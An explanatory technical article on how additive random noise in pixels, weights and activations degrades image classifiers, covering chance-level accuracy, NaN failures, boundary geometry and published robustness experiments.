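# Random noise and image classifiers: why accuracy falls to chance, why gradients become NaN, and which designs resist

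## Image classifiers, additive noise and the two kinds of failure

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in these operations, called weights. Additive noise consists of random numbers added to the pixels, the weights or the intermediate values, regardless of what the picture shows. With enough noise, the labels become no more accurate than random guesses. Noise during training can also make the calculation break down, so that the measure of error becomes NaN ("not a number"). These two failures are easy to confuse because they can produce the same accuracy.

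### From pixels to class scores

A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest network type in use for such pictures, passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes

$$a = Wx + b, \qquad x' = f(a).$$

Here $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ a table of weights, $b$ a list of constants (the biases) and $f$ a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $x'$ comes from one unit, which takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below and applies $f$ to it. The number that a unit passes on is its activation. Without $f$ the whole stack would collapse into a single table of weights, so the nonlinearity is essential. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit,

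$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a),$$

which lets positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, explain the preference for it: the slope of the older sigmoid function vanishes away from zero, which stalls learning in deep networks, while the slope of ReLU stays at 1 for every positive input. The sigmoid does squeeze its output into the range from 0 to 1, however, and ReLU has no ceiling.

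An MLP treats two neighbouring pixels exactly like two pixels at opposite corners. A convolutional network (CNN) has locality built in. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel $K$, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position:

$$z(u,v) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} K(c,i,j)\,x(c,\,u+i,\,v+j) + b,$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels and $i,j$ over the few pixels under the kernel. The result is again a picture of sorts, a feature map that is large wherever the local pattern matches the kernel. Sharing weights in this way saves a great many of them. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, give the count for small colour pictures: a dense first layer with 512 units needs more than 1.57 million parameters, and a convolutional layer with 64 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels needs 1,792.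 Between convolutions most CNNs shrink the feature maps by pooling, which replaces each small block (often 2 by 2) with its largest value or its average. Stacking and pooling widen the view of the later units. Two 3-by-3 layers in a row already cover 5 by 5 pixels. At the end a small MLP usually turns the last feature maps into class scores.

Those raw scores, one per class, are the logits. The predicted label is simply the class with the largest logit. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function,

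$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

so that logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses this to subtract the largest logit before taking exponentials, since the exponential of a large number can overflow the computer's number format. It also means that only differences between logits matter. Noise changes the label when it lifts some rival's logit above that of the winner, and otherwise the label stays as it was.

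### Loss, gradients and training

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture with correct class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y.$$

The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01. At a probability of exactly zero, the loss is not finite because it involves the logarithm of zero. Both Hanada and Erkek et al. add a tiny positive constant inside the logarithm to prevent this. A network that gives all $K$ classes equal probability has a loss of $\log K$, which is about 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

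The training program then changes every weight and bias slightly, in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of pictures. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\theta$ is the list of all weights and biases, $g$ is the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each of them) and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

Backpropagation is the method for computing $g$. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first. At the logits the slope is very simple, $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others, and each layer then hands the slopes down according to

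$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\mathsf T}\!\left( f'(a) \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'} \right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The slope for a weight is the bracketed quantity times the activation that came in through that weight. The gain in speed is enormous. By Hanada's estimate, finding the slopes of a network with a million parameters by nudging each one in turn would take about a million forward passes, and backpropagation takes one forward and one backward.

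In these formulas, the backward pass multiplies by one table of weights after another, and the weight gradients contain the activations, so anything, such as noise, that inflates the weights or activations also inflates the gradients. At test time, the weights are fixed and the network only runs forwards, so it computes no gradients.

### The benchmark pictures

Research on noise mostly uses four public collections, and they differ a good deal in picture size and in the number of classes.

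| Dataset | Picture | Numbers per picture | Classes | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 1% |
| ImageNet (challenge set) | 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

MNIST holds handwritten digits, with 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, 10,000 of them for testing. The photographs are so small that people also struggle to recognize some of them. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset with finer categories. The full ImageNet collection has more than 14 million pictures, but "ImageNet" in papers on classifiers nearly always means the subset that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. This subset has 1,281,167 pictures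 for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with one correct label. The ImageNet picture size in the table comes from *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016); many networks then crop the picture to 224 by 224.

Chance accuracy is the expected accuracy of predictions that don't depend on the picture. Suppose a classifier answers class $k$ with probability $q_k$ for every picture, and a fraction $\pi_k$ of the test pictures belongs to that class. Its expected accuracy is $\sum_k q_k \pi_k$. If there are $K$ equally frequent classes, this equals $1/K$ for any choice of the $q_k$. CIFAR-10 has ten equally frequent classes, so random guessing and answering "ship" every time both have an expected accuracy of 10%. MNIST's classes are only approximately balanced. Its 10,000 test digits include 1,135 ones and 892 fives, so a constant answer scores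 between 8.9% and 11.4%, depending on the digit.

### Gaussian and uniform noise

In the standard setting every pixel gets its own independent random number, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + n_i$. With Gaussian noise the $n_i$ follow the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. About 68% of them lie within $\sigma$ of zero and about 95% within $2\sigma$, and there is no strict upper limit. With uniform noise on $[-a, a]$ every value in the interval is equally likely and nothing falls outside it. Its variance is

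$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} n^2\,dn = \frac{a^2}{3},$$

so its standard deviation is $a/\sqrt{3}$. Uniform noise on $[-0.3, 0.3]$ thus has the same noise level as Gaussian noise with $\sigma \approx 0.17$, a little over half of what the figure 0.3 suggests at first glance.

The standard deviation is the right number to match because each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of many pixels. A sum of many independent random numbers is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution, and its spread depends only on $\sigma$ and the weights. This argument is weaker for a kernel that covers only a handful of pixels, and it assumes noise with mean zero. Many programming libraries draw uniform numbers from 0 to 1 by default, so adding $b$ times such a number to each pixel brightens the picture by $b/2$ on average, besides adding noise of level $b/\sqrt{12}$. A noise level also means little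 without its pixel scale, because $\sigma = 0.1$ on pixels from 0 to 1 is $\sigma = 25.5$ on pixels from 0 to 255.

### Where noise enters, and where it comes from

Noise can reach a layer through its input, its weights or its output. With all three at once, and leaving out the bias, the layer computes

$$y = (W + N_W)(x + n_x) + n_y.$$

In the first layer, $n_x$ is noise on the image. The term $n_y$ is activation noise, added to the weighted sum or to the value after $f$. Input, weight and activation noise have different effects even when their standard deviations are equal. The weights transform input noise into $W n_x$. Weight noise adds $N_W x$, whose spread is proportional to the overall size of $x$, so it is larger when activations are strong. The size of activation noise doesn't depend on the weights or the input.

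Cameras are the everyday source of image noise. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models the recorded image as the clean signal plus a sum of noise terms. Rounding brightness to a finite number of levels with spacing $q$ adds roughly uniform noise on $[-q/2, q/2]$, with a noise level of only about 0.001 for an ordinary 8-bit picture. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which engineers usually approximate as Gaussian. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons and follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance grows in proportion to the pixel's brightness. Another term is noise shared by a whole row of pixels.

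Independent Gaussian noise of one fixed level simplifies the noise that cameras produce. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out that shot noise depends on the image and that even a perfect sensor could not avoid it. The same paper finds that real read noise has longer tails than a Gaussian, so extreme values are more frequent. Results with Gaussian noise are still a reasonable first guide to noisy photographs, but they may not hold for very dark scenes.

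Noise on weights and activations comes mainly from analog hardware. Ordinary digital chips store weights exactly, up to rounding. Analog chips give up some of that exactness to use less energy. They store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and use currents to multiply and add. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies the two dominant errors as imprecise writing of the weights and rounding in the converters between digital and analog signals. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) reports comparable problems in optical computing and resistive memory.

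*ASSERT* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this kind to measurements from physical flash-memory chips, with Gaussian noise on both the weights and the output. Its application is image generation, but the noise model describes the chip's multiplications, not the task. The weight noise stays the same for as long as a network sits on the chip, while the output noise is new at every multiplication. Averaging the logits over several runs of the same picture therefore reduces the output noise but not the weight noise, which has in effect replaced the network with a slightly different one. In the fitted model, the variance of the weight noise also increases with the size of the weight, so a single $\sigma$ for all weights is again a simplification.

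All of this can happen at test time to a network trained on clean data. Noise in training is more often deliberate. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) surveys decades of work on noise-injected training, in which researchers add noise to inputs, hidden units or weights while the network learns, mainly to stop it from memorising its examples and to prepare it for faulty components. It also covers noise on target labels and gradients, which exist only during training.

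The last source of noise is an attacker. *Foolbox*, a software package by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) for testing how easily classifiers fail, groups attacks by whether they need the model's gradients, its scores or only its predicted label. Additive Gaussian and additive uniform noise are in the third group, and they use the label only to find the smallest noise level that causes an error. An attacker who picks the level in advance needs nothing from the model, which makes a random-noise attack easy to carry out but also weak.

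An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change that someone searches for in order to cause an error. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define it as the smallest change $r$, measured by its length $\|r\|_2$, that gives the picture a different label. For random noise, they pick a direction at random and measure how far the picture must move along it before the label changes. This distance is never shorter than the adversarial one, and in pictures with thousands of pixels it is usually far longer. *Foolbox* includes a method that finds comparably small perturbations from the labels alone, with many queries, so their statement that finding the worst case requires full knowledge of the model is a little too strong as a practical rule. Adversarial perturbations can push accuracy to zero, whereas overwhelming random noise reduces it to chance because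 the predictions no longer depend on the picture.

### Uninformative predictions and broken arithmetic

When noise hides the content of a picture, the network's calculations still work. The logits are finite, the softmax probabilities add up to 1, and the network returns a label, often with high confidence, but the label no longer depends on what the picture shows. The loss is also finite. With $K$ classes, it is near $\log K$ if the probabilities are even and larger if the network gives high probability to wrong labels. If the noise was only in the test pictures, the weights are unchanged and the network is as accurate as before on clean pictures. The same failure can occur in training. A network trained only on pictures whose content is hidden by noise has nothing useful to learn from, and on new ones it can do no better than a loss of $\log K$.

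The other kind of failure is NaN, the value that computer arithmetic returns for operations without a defined answer, such as infinity minus infinity or zero divided by zero. The infinities usually come from overflow, when a value grows too large for the number format. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN logit makes the softmax denominator NaN, and with it every probability. One NaN in the gradient turns a weight into NaN at the next update, and the following forward pass spreads it to everything that depends on that weight. Removing the noise then doesn't help, because the weights remain NaN. The only remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the network or start training again.

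Accuracy alone may not distinguish the two failures. When all the logits are NaN, the standard function for finding the largest entry in the numerical library NumPy returns the first position. The network therefore predicts the first class for every image and scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 and 9.8% on MNIST, much like a working network on images too noisy to classify. Checking whether the logits and the loss are finite shows which failure has occurred.

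## How much noise in the image it takes to reach chance accuracy

Whether noise changes the label a network gives a picture depends mainly on how close the picture is to one the network labels differently. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each color value in the picture. The network divides this space into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. Noise changes the label if it moves the point across a boundary.

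### A flat boundary between two classes

The calculation is easiest for a linear classifier with two classes, which picks the first class whenever the score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ is positive. Its boundary is the flat surface where $f = 0$, and a picture with a positive score lies at distance $r = f(x)/\|w\|$ from it. Gaussian noise $n$ of level $\sigma$ changes the score by $w\cdot n$. This is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$. The picture crosses the boundary with probability

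$$P\big(w\cdot n < -f(x)\big) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{f(x)}{\sigma\|w\|}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $t$. The number of pixels has dropped out. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ in any number of dimensions.

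The length of the whole noise vector grows with the number of dimensions $d$. Its square is a sum of $d$ squares, each with mean $\sigma^2$, so the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it barely varies from one draw to the next. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. If an image is at distance $r = 0.25$ from the boundary, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves it about 2.8, eleven times that distance, but changes the label only about 3 times in 10 million. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise has length about 14 and changes the label 16% of the time.

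| σ | Length of the noise | Label changes, r = 0.25 | Label changes, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.00003% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 14 | 16% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 31% | 42% |
| 1 | 55 | 40% | 46% |

With two classes and a flat boundary, the error rate rises slowly toward one half as $\sigma$ grows and never exceeds it. At $\sigma = 1$, the picture at $r = 0.25$ still keeps its label 60% of the time. With ten classes, several boundaries surround each picture, and the error rate can rise to 90%.

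### Random directions and the factor √d

Fawzi and colleagues compare the distance to the decision boundary along a random direction with the shortest distance, $r$. In an input space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the boundary is flat, the distance along the random direction is therefore about $r\sqrt{d}$. For ImageNet pictures cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so random noise has to be hundreds of times longer than the worst-case perturbation to reach the boundary.

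Most of this advantage disappears if an attacker can search even a small random subspace for the best perturbation. If the subspace has $m$ dimensions, the distance drops to about $r\sqrt{d/m}$, which is only $10r$ when $m$ is 1% of $d$. Fawzi and colleagues checked this formula with LeNet, an early CNN, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with two larger CNNs, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every subspace size they list, down to 1% of $d$. The distance along a single random direction is harder to predict, because the cosine can happen to be very close to zero.

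*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the argument to other noise distributions. One test added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with more noise on brighter ones, which crudely imitates shot noise. It measured how long the noise vector had to be to change VGG-19's label 15% of the time. Across 30,000 ImageNet pictures, this length was mostly between $0.5\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$ times the adversarial distance, and sometimes more for pictures with large white areas.

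At a fixed noise level $\sigma$, extra pixels make an image safer only if they increase $r$. The noise vector also grows by the factor $\sqrt{d}$, and the two effects cancel, which is why $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ contains no $d$.

### What curvature changes

Real decision boundaries are not flat. Suppose the boundary bends around the picture like the inside of a large sphere with radius $R$. Sideways movement then also brings the picture closer to it: a sideways step of length $L$ uses up about $L^2/(2R)$ of the remaining distance. Since nearly all of the noise is sideways, $L^2$ is about $\sigma^2 d$, and the probability of crossing becomes roughly

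$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r - \sigma^2 d/(2R)}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the boundary bends away from the picture instead, the minus sign before $\sigma^2 d/(2R)$ becomes a plus. For the CIFAR-10 picture at $r = 0.25$, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 1{,}000$, the error rate is 16% if the boundary is flat, 27% if it bends towards the picture and 8% if it bends away.

Even very slight curvature therefore matters, so the mathematical guarantee has a strict condition. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature through the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For one random direction, their theorem requires that ball to have a radius of at least $5dr$, which is 3,840 in this example, while no two CIFAR-10 pictures can be more than 55 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. To support it, they show two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks, which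 look almost straight except where two boundaries meet. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because bends too small to see in any one slice can add up over thousands of directions.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The flat-boundary formula can also estimate the distance from an image to the nearest error. If noise of level $\sigma$ causes an error rate $\mu$ below one half, that distance should be $r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies an error only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy copy is 5.5 away.

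Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level $\sigma$ at which 1% of noisy copies got a wrong label. They also followed the network's gradients to the nearest error they could find, at distance $r$. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line, $r = 2.33\sigma$. One CIFAR-10 picture had an error rate of about 1.7% at $\sigma = 0.05$, which predicts a nearest error at distance 0.11, and the gradient search found one at 0.12. The search can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits. A network trained on adversarial perturbations departed the most from the line, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied.

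They also give a result that holds for any classifier, even if its boundary isn't flat. If a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies gets a wrong label, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This follows because, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space lies furthest from a typical random point among all regions with the same probability. The bound is on the distance from a noisy copy to an error, so the theorem alone doesn't show that there is an error near the clean picture.

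MNIST fits the linear picture less well. Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 96.9% at $\sigma = 0.3$. An adversarially trained network, built to resist small perturbations, reached 78.2% at the same noise level. They attribute this to its learning a brightness threshold that turns each pixel black or white, a trick that works only on such images. When they kept only the part of the noise in the 100 directions along which digits vary most, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 63.3%. For a flat boundary, removing part of the noise can only lower the error rate, so either the boundary curves sharply in those directions or the two kinds of noise differed in some further way, such as clipping.

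### Two thousand random perturbations per picture

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison of random and adversarial perturbations in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split three datasets of small images into two-class problems, trained a CNN on each problem, and used gradients to look for a small adversarial perturbation of each image. When they found one, with length $\epsilon$, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball of radius $\epsilon$, then from balls with 2, 5 and 10 times that radius. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks with all 1,000 classes.

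The last three columns below show the share of the adversarially vulnerable test pictures that at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused the classifier to get wrong. All figures for the small-picture datasets are medians over two-class problems.

| Dataset | d | Adversarially vulnerable | Random, 2ε | Random, 5ε | Random, 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
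| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

These percentages overstate the harm from a single noisy copy, because an image counts as a failure if even one of its 2,000 copies is misclassified. They also show that random sampling is poor at finding weaknesses. Almost every ImageNet picture had an adversarial perturbation, yet 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long usually caused no error. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary at a fixed distance, the chance that a random perturbation of fixed length reaches it shrinks exponentially as the dimension $d$ grows.

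The numbers don't match a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$, though. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so perturbations from the ball of radius $10\epsilon$ act much like Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 10\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. If the boundary were flat, each CIFAR-10 perturbation would cross it with probability $\Phi(-5.5)$, and 2,000 attempts would find an error for about 3 pictures in 100,000. The experiment found errors for 41 in 100. The most likely explanation is that the gradient attack found an error but not the nearest one. True distances of about 0.63 times the measured ones would produce the observed share, and so could a curved boundary.

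All of these experiments used network designs from 2016 or earlier. Newer evidence measures accuracy, not distances. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models, including vision transformers, with Gaussian noise and found that design choices could raise accuracy by up to 21.6 percentage points. One network's breaking point therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

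### Why very strong noise gives 1/K

On a balanced test set with $K$ classes, a network that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of $1/K$, the same as chance. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it gets exactly 1,000 right, while random guessing gets 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 30.

Strong noise makes a classifier's answer independent of the label because noisy copies of different pictures look alike. If two pictures are equally likely and a distance $D$ apart, no method can identify which one a noisy copy came from with probability above $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$. This limit approaches one half only when $\sigma$ is large compared with $D$. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 0.3 in every value are about 17 apart, so at $\sigma = 1$ an ideal method would still distinguish them almost perfectly, provided the noisy values are not clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Classifying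 an unfamiliar picture is much harder than telling two known pictures apart, but Ford and colleagues report 54% accuracy on ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.8$ for a network trained at that noise level. When an ordinary network falls to chance at a lower noise level, the picture usually still contains information that the network has not learned to use.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on clean images and tested them on increasingly distorted ones. As the distortion increased, the predicted probabilities tended to drift towards a constant close to the class frequencies in the training data. The researchers trace this to the later layers, where activations from distorted images overlap less with the directions to which the weights respond. The weighted sums therefore shrink, and the output depends mostly on the biases,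 which alone produce something close to the training frequencies.

With ten balanced classes, that means each probability is near 0.1. The same class may then have the largest logit for almost every picture because of a tiny difference in the biases. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, so a network can also be confidently wrong on heavily noised images.

A model that gives nearly the same answer to every image scores about $1/K$ only on a balanced test. *What do your logits know?* (2026), a study of vision-language models (which answer questions about pictures), found that noise tended to flip answers from "Yes" to "No". Accuracy fell towards 0, and Gaussian noise did the most damage overall. A model that always answers "No" can score near zero only if nearly all the correct answers are "Yes". It would have scored 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

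The gradients also do not overflow. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to correctly classified pictures and found that the length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels rose smoothly. When they started from adversarial pictures instead, a little noise restored the correct label because the adversarial perturbation was itself fragile. With much more noise, the predictions became random, and the gradient lengths for the original and adversarial classes converged to a single value. The weights stayed fixed, so these results do not cover how noise affects the weight gradients during training.

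### Noise or brightness?

If the noise has a mean $m$ other than zero, which brightens or darkens the whole picture, the linear classifier's error rate becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r + ms}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\|w\|}.$$

The brightness shift has no effect if the weights sum to zero. Otherwise it pushes every picture in the same direction, which helps one class and hurts the other. Unlike the random part, it does not average out over many pixels. The shift can easily be larger than the random part. For example, uniform random numbers between 0 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.087, so on a CIFAR-10 picture they add a brightness shift of length 8.3 and random noise of length 4.8.

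CNNs usually remain accurate when brightness changes. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on a standard set of distortions, and its accuracy averaged 94.0% on brightened images and 59.3% on images with shot noise. Their ImageNet network scored 68.6% with changed brightness and 40.3% with Gaussian noise. The distortions were not equal in size, so these results don't prove that the variance always causes the drop in accuracy. A cleaner experiment would subtract the mean from the noise and test the constant shift separately.

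Even that is not quite enough if the software clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1. On a black background, clipping sets negative values to 0, which gives the noise a mean of about $0.4\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the background of an MNIST digit brightens by 0.12 on average, and the standard deviation of its noise drops from 0.3 to about 0.18.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, found that correctly classified MNIST and ImageNet pictures were remarkably stable under Gaussian noise, even when its variance was many times that of an adversarial distortion. They describe the noise as also having the same mean as the distortion, which they list as 27.5 out of 255 for their MNIST CNN and 118.4 for their ImageNet network. The second figure would be nearly half the brightness range, so it may partly reflect how they stored the pixels. Their result supports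 robustness to noise, but it can't separate the effect of variance from that of brightness.

### Noise levels at which accuracy holds and fails

On MNIST, accuracy was still 96.9% at $\sigma = 0.3$, so the claim that ordinary classifiers collapse is wrong at that noise level. CIFAR-10 networks are much more fragile. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer CNN, with uniform noise. The noise levels below follow from the bounds they give.

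| Uniform noise | σ | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 93.6% |
| ±0.03 | 0.017 | 92.6% |
| ±0.07 | 0.040 | 85.2% |
| ±0.1 | 0.058 | 70.7% |

Noise of level 0.02 hardly lowers accuracy, and noise of level 0.06 removes almost a quarter of it but leaves it seven times as high as chance. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) tested stronger noise in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. They turned 20% of the pixels black or white at random, and the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained only on clean pictures dropped to about 25%. For any picture, the root-mean-square change to the pixels is between 0.22 and 0.32. The comparison is indirect because black and white dots are not Gaussian noise, but the result suggests that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets close to 10% accuracy only at a noise level of a few tenths.

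On ImageNet, Ford's network averaged 40.3% accuracy in Gaussian noise, down from 75.9% on clean pictures but still about 400 times chance. Random noise can therefore reduce an ordinary colour-picture classifier to guessing only if it is strong enough for anyone looking at the picture to notice at once.

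## Noise in weights and activations, and what batch normalisation does to it

Pixel noise enters a classifier only at the first layer, but noise in the weights or activations enters at every layer, so each layer further distorts values that earlier layers have already distorted. Weight noise builds up much faster than activation noise. Normalisation layers can limit the distortion or make it worse.

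### How weight noise compounds

A common way to initialise an MLP with $n$ units in every layer and no biases is to draw every weight at random, with mean zero and variance $2/n$. If the mean squared activation entering a layer is $q$, each unit's weighted sum has variance $n \cdot (2/n) \cdot q = 2q$. ReLU sets the negative half of these sums to zero, which halves their mean square back to $q$, so the signal keeps its size however deep the network is.

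Independent noise of level $\sigma$ on every weight raises the variance of a weight from $2/n$ to $2/n + \sigma^2$. The mean squared activation after the layer becomes

$$q' = \frac{1}{2}\,n\left(\frac{2}{n} + \sigma^2\right) q = \left(1 + \frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\right) q.$$

If $\sigma_w = \sqrt{2/n}$ is the spread of the clean weights and $\rho = \sigma/\sigma_w$ is the relative noise level, the factor is $1 + \rho^2$. A value of $\sigma$ that is harmless in a narrow layer can therefore be ruinous in a wide one, because the clean weights there are smaller.

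With $n = 1024$, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.044. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ is more than twice as large and multiplies the mean square of the signal by 6.12 at each layer, or by 229 over three layers. The part of the signal that passed only through clean weights keeps its original size, so after three layers it accounts for 1/229, or 0.44%, of the variance of the weighted sums.

| σ | σ relative to the weights (ρ) | Growth per layer | Clean share after 3 layers | Clean share after 10 layers |
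|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.0005 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.05 | 86% | 61% |
| 0.03 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.26 | 6.12 | 0.44% | 0.000001% |

The predicted label goes wrong because the random part of the signal outweighs the clean part. Growth in the activations alone would not change the label, since multiplying every activation by the same positive number multiplies every logit by it too, and the largest logit stays the largest. The growth matters more in training, where huge logits raise the loss and, in a deep enough network, overflow the number format.

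Noise on the activations builds up far more slowly. If each weighted sum receives its own random number of level $\sigma$, the same calculation gives $q' = q + \sigma^2/2$, so each layer adds a fixed amount to the mean square instead of multiplying it. Starting from $q = 1$, ten layers with $\sigma = 0.1$ raise the mean square to 1.05, while weight noise of the same level multiplies it by about 74 million.

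The formula also applies to a CNN if $n$ is the number of values under one kernel, which is 576 for a 3-by-3 kernel on 64 channels. It assumes that nothing rescales the activations between layers. The split into a clean and a noisy part is exact only without ReLU, since noise also changes which units ReLU sets to zero. The strongest assumption is that trained weights behave like random ones. Training concentrates the useful part of a weight matrix in a few directions, while noise spreads evenly over all of them, so a trained network should lose less than the table suggests.

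### Noise in all layers at once

In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) found the same compounding when they added noise to weights during training. At each step they drew random noise, computed the gradient at the noisy weights and used that gradient to update the clean weights. Small noise should steer training towards solutions that don't depend on the exact value of any weight.

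Their simplest case is a network with two tables of weights and no nonlinearity. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are tables of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, the output for an input $x$ is

$$(W_2 + \sigma E_2)(W_1 + \sigma E_1)x = W_2W_1x + \sigma(W_2E_1 + E_2W_1)x + \sigma^2 E_2E_1x.$$

For a squared-error loss $R$ over $N$ training examples, averaging over the noise gives exactly

$$R_\sigma = R + \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}\Big(\|W_2\|^2\|X\|^2 + d_2\|W_1X^{\mathsf T}\|^2\Big) + \frac{\sigma^4}{2N}\,d_1d_2\|X\|^2.$$

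Here $X$ is the table of training inputs, $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, $d_1$ is the number of hidden units and $d_2$ is the number of outputs. The bracket is the useful part because it penalises large weights. This penalty stays about the same in wider networks if individual weights shrink with the width, as they do in the paper's set-up. The last term comes from $E_2E_1$, the product of the two layers' noise. It contains no weights, so training cannot reduce it, and it grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

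With 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units, 10 outputs and $\sigma = 0.1$, the last term is about 100 times as large as the useful penalty at the start of training. With 10 hidden units, the two would be about equal.

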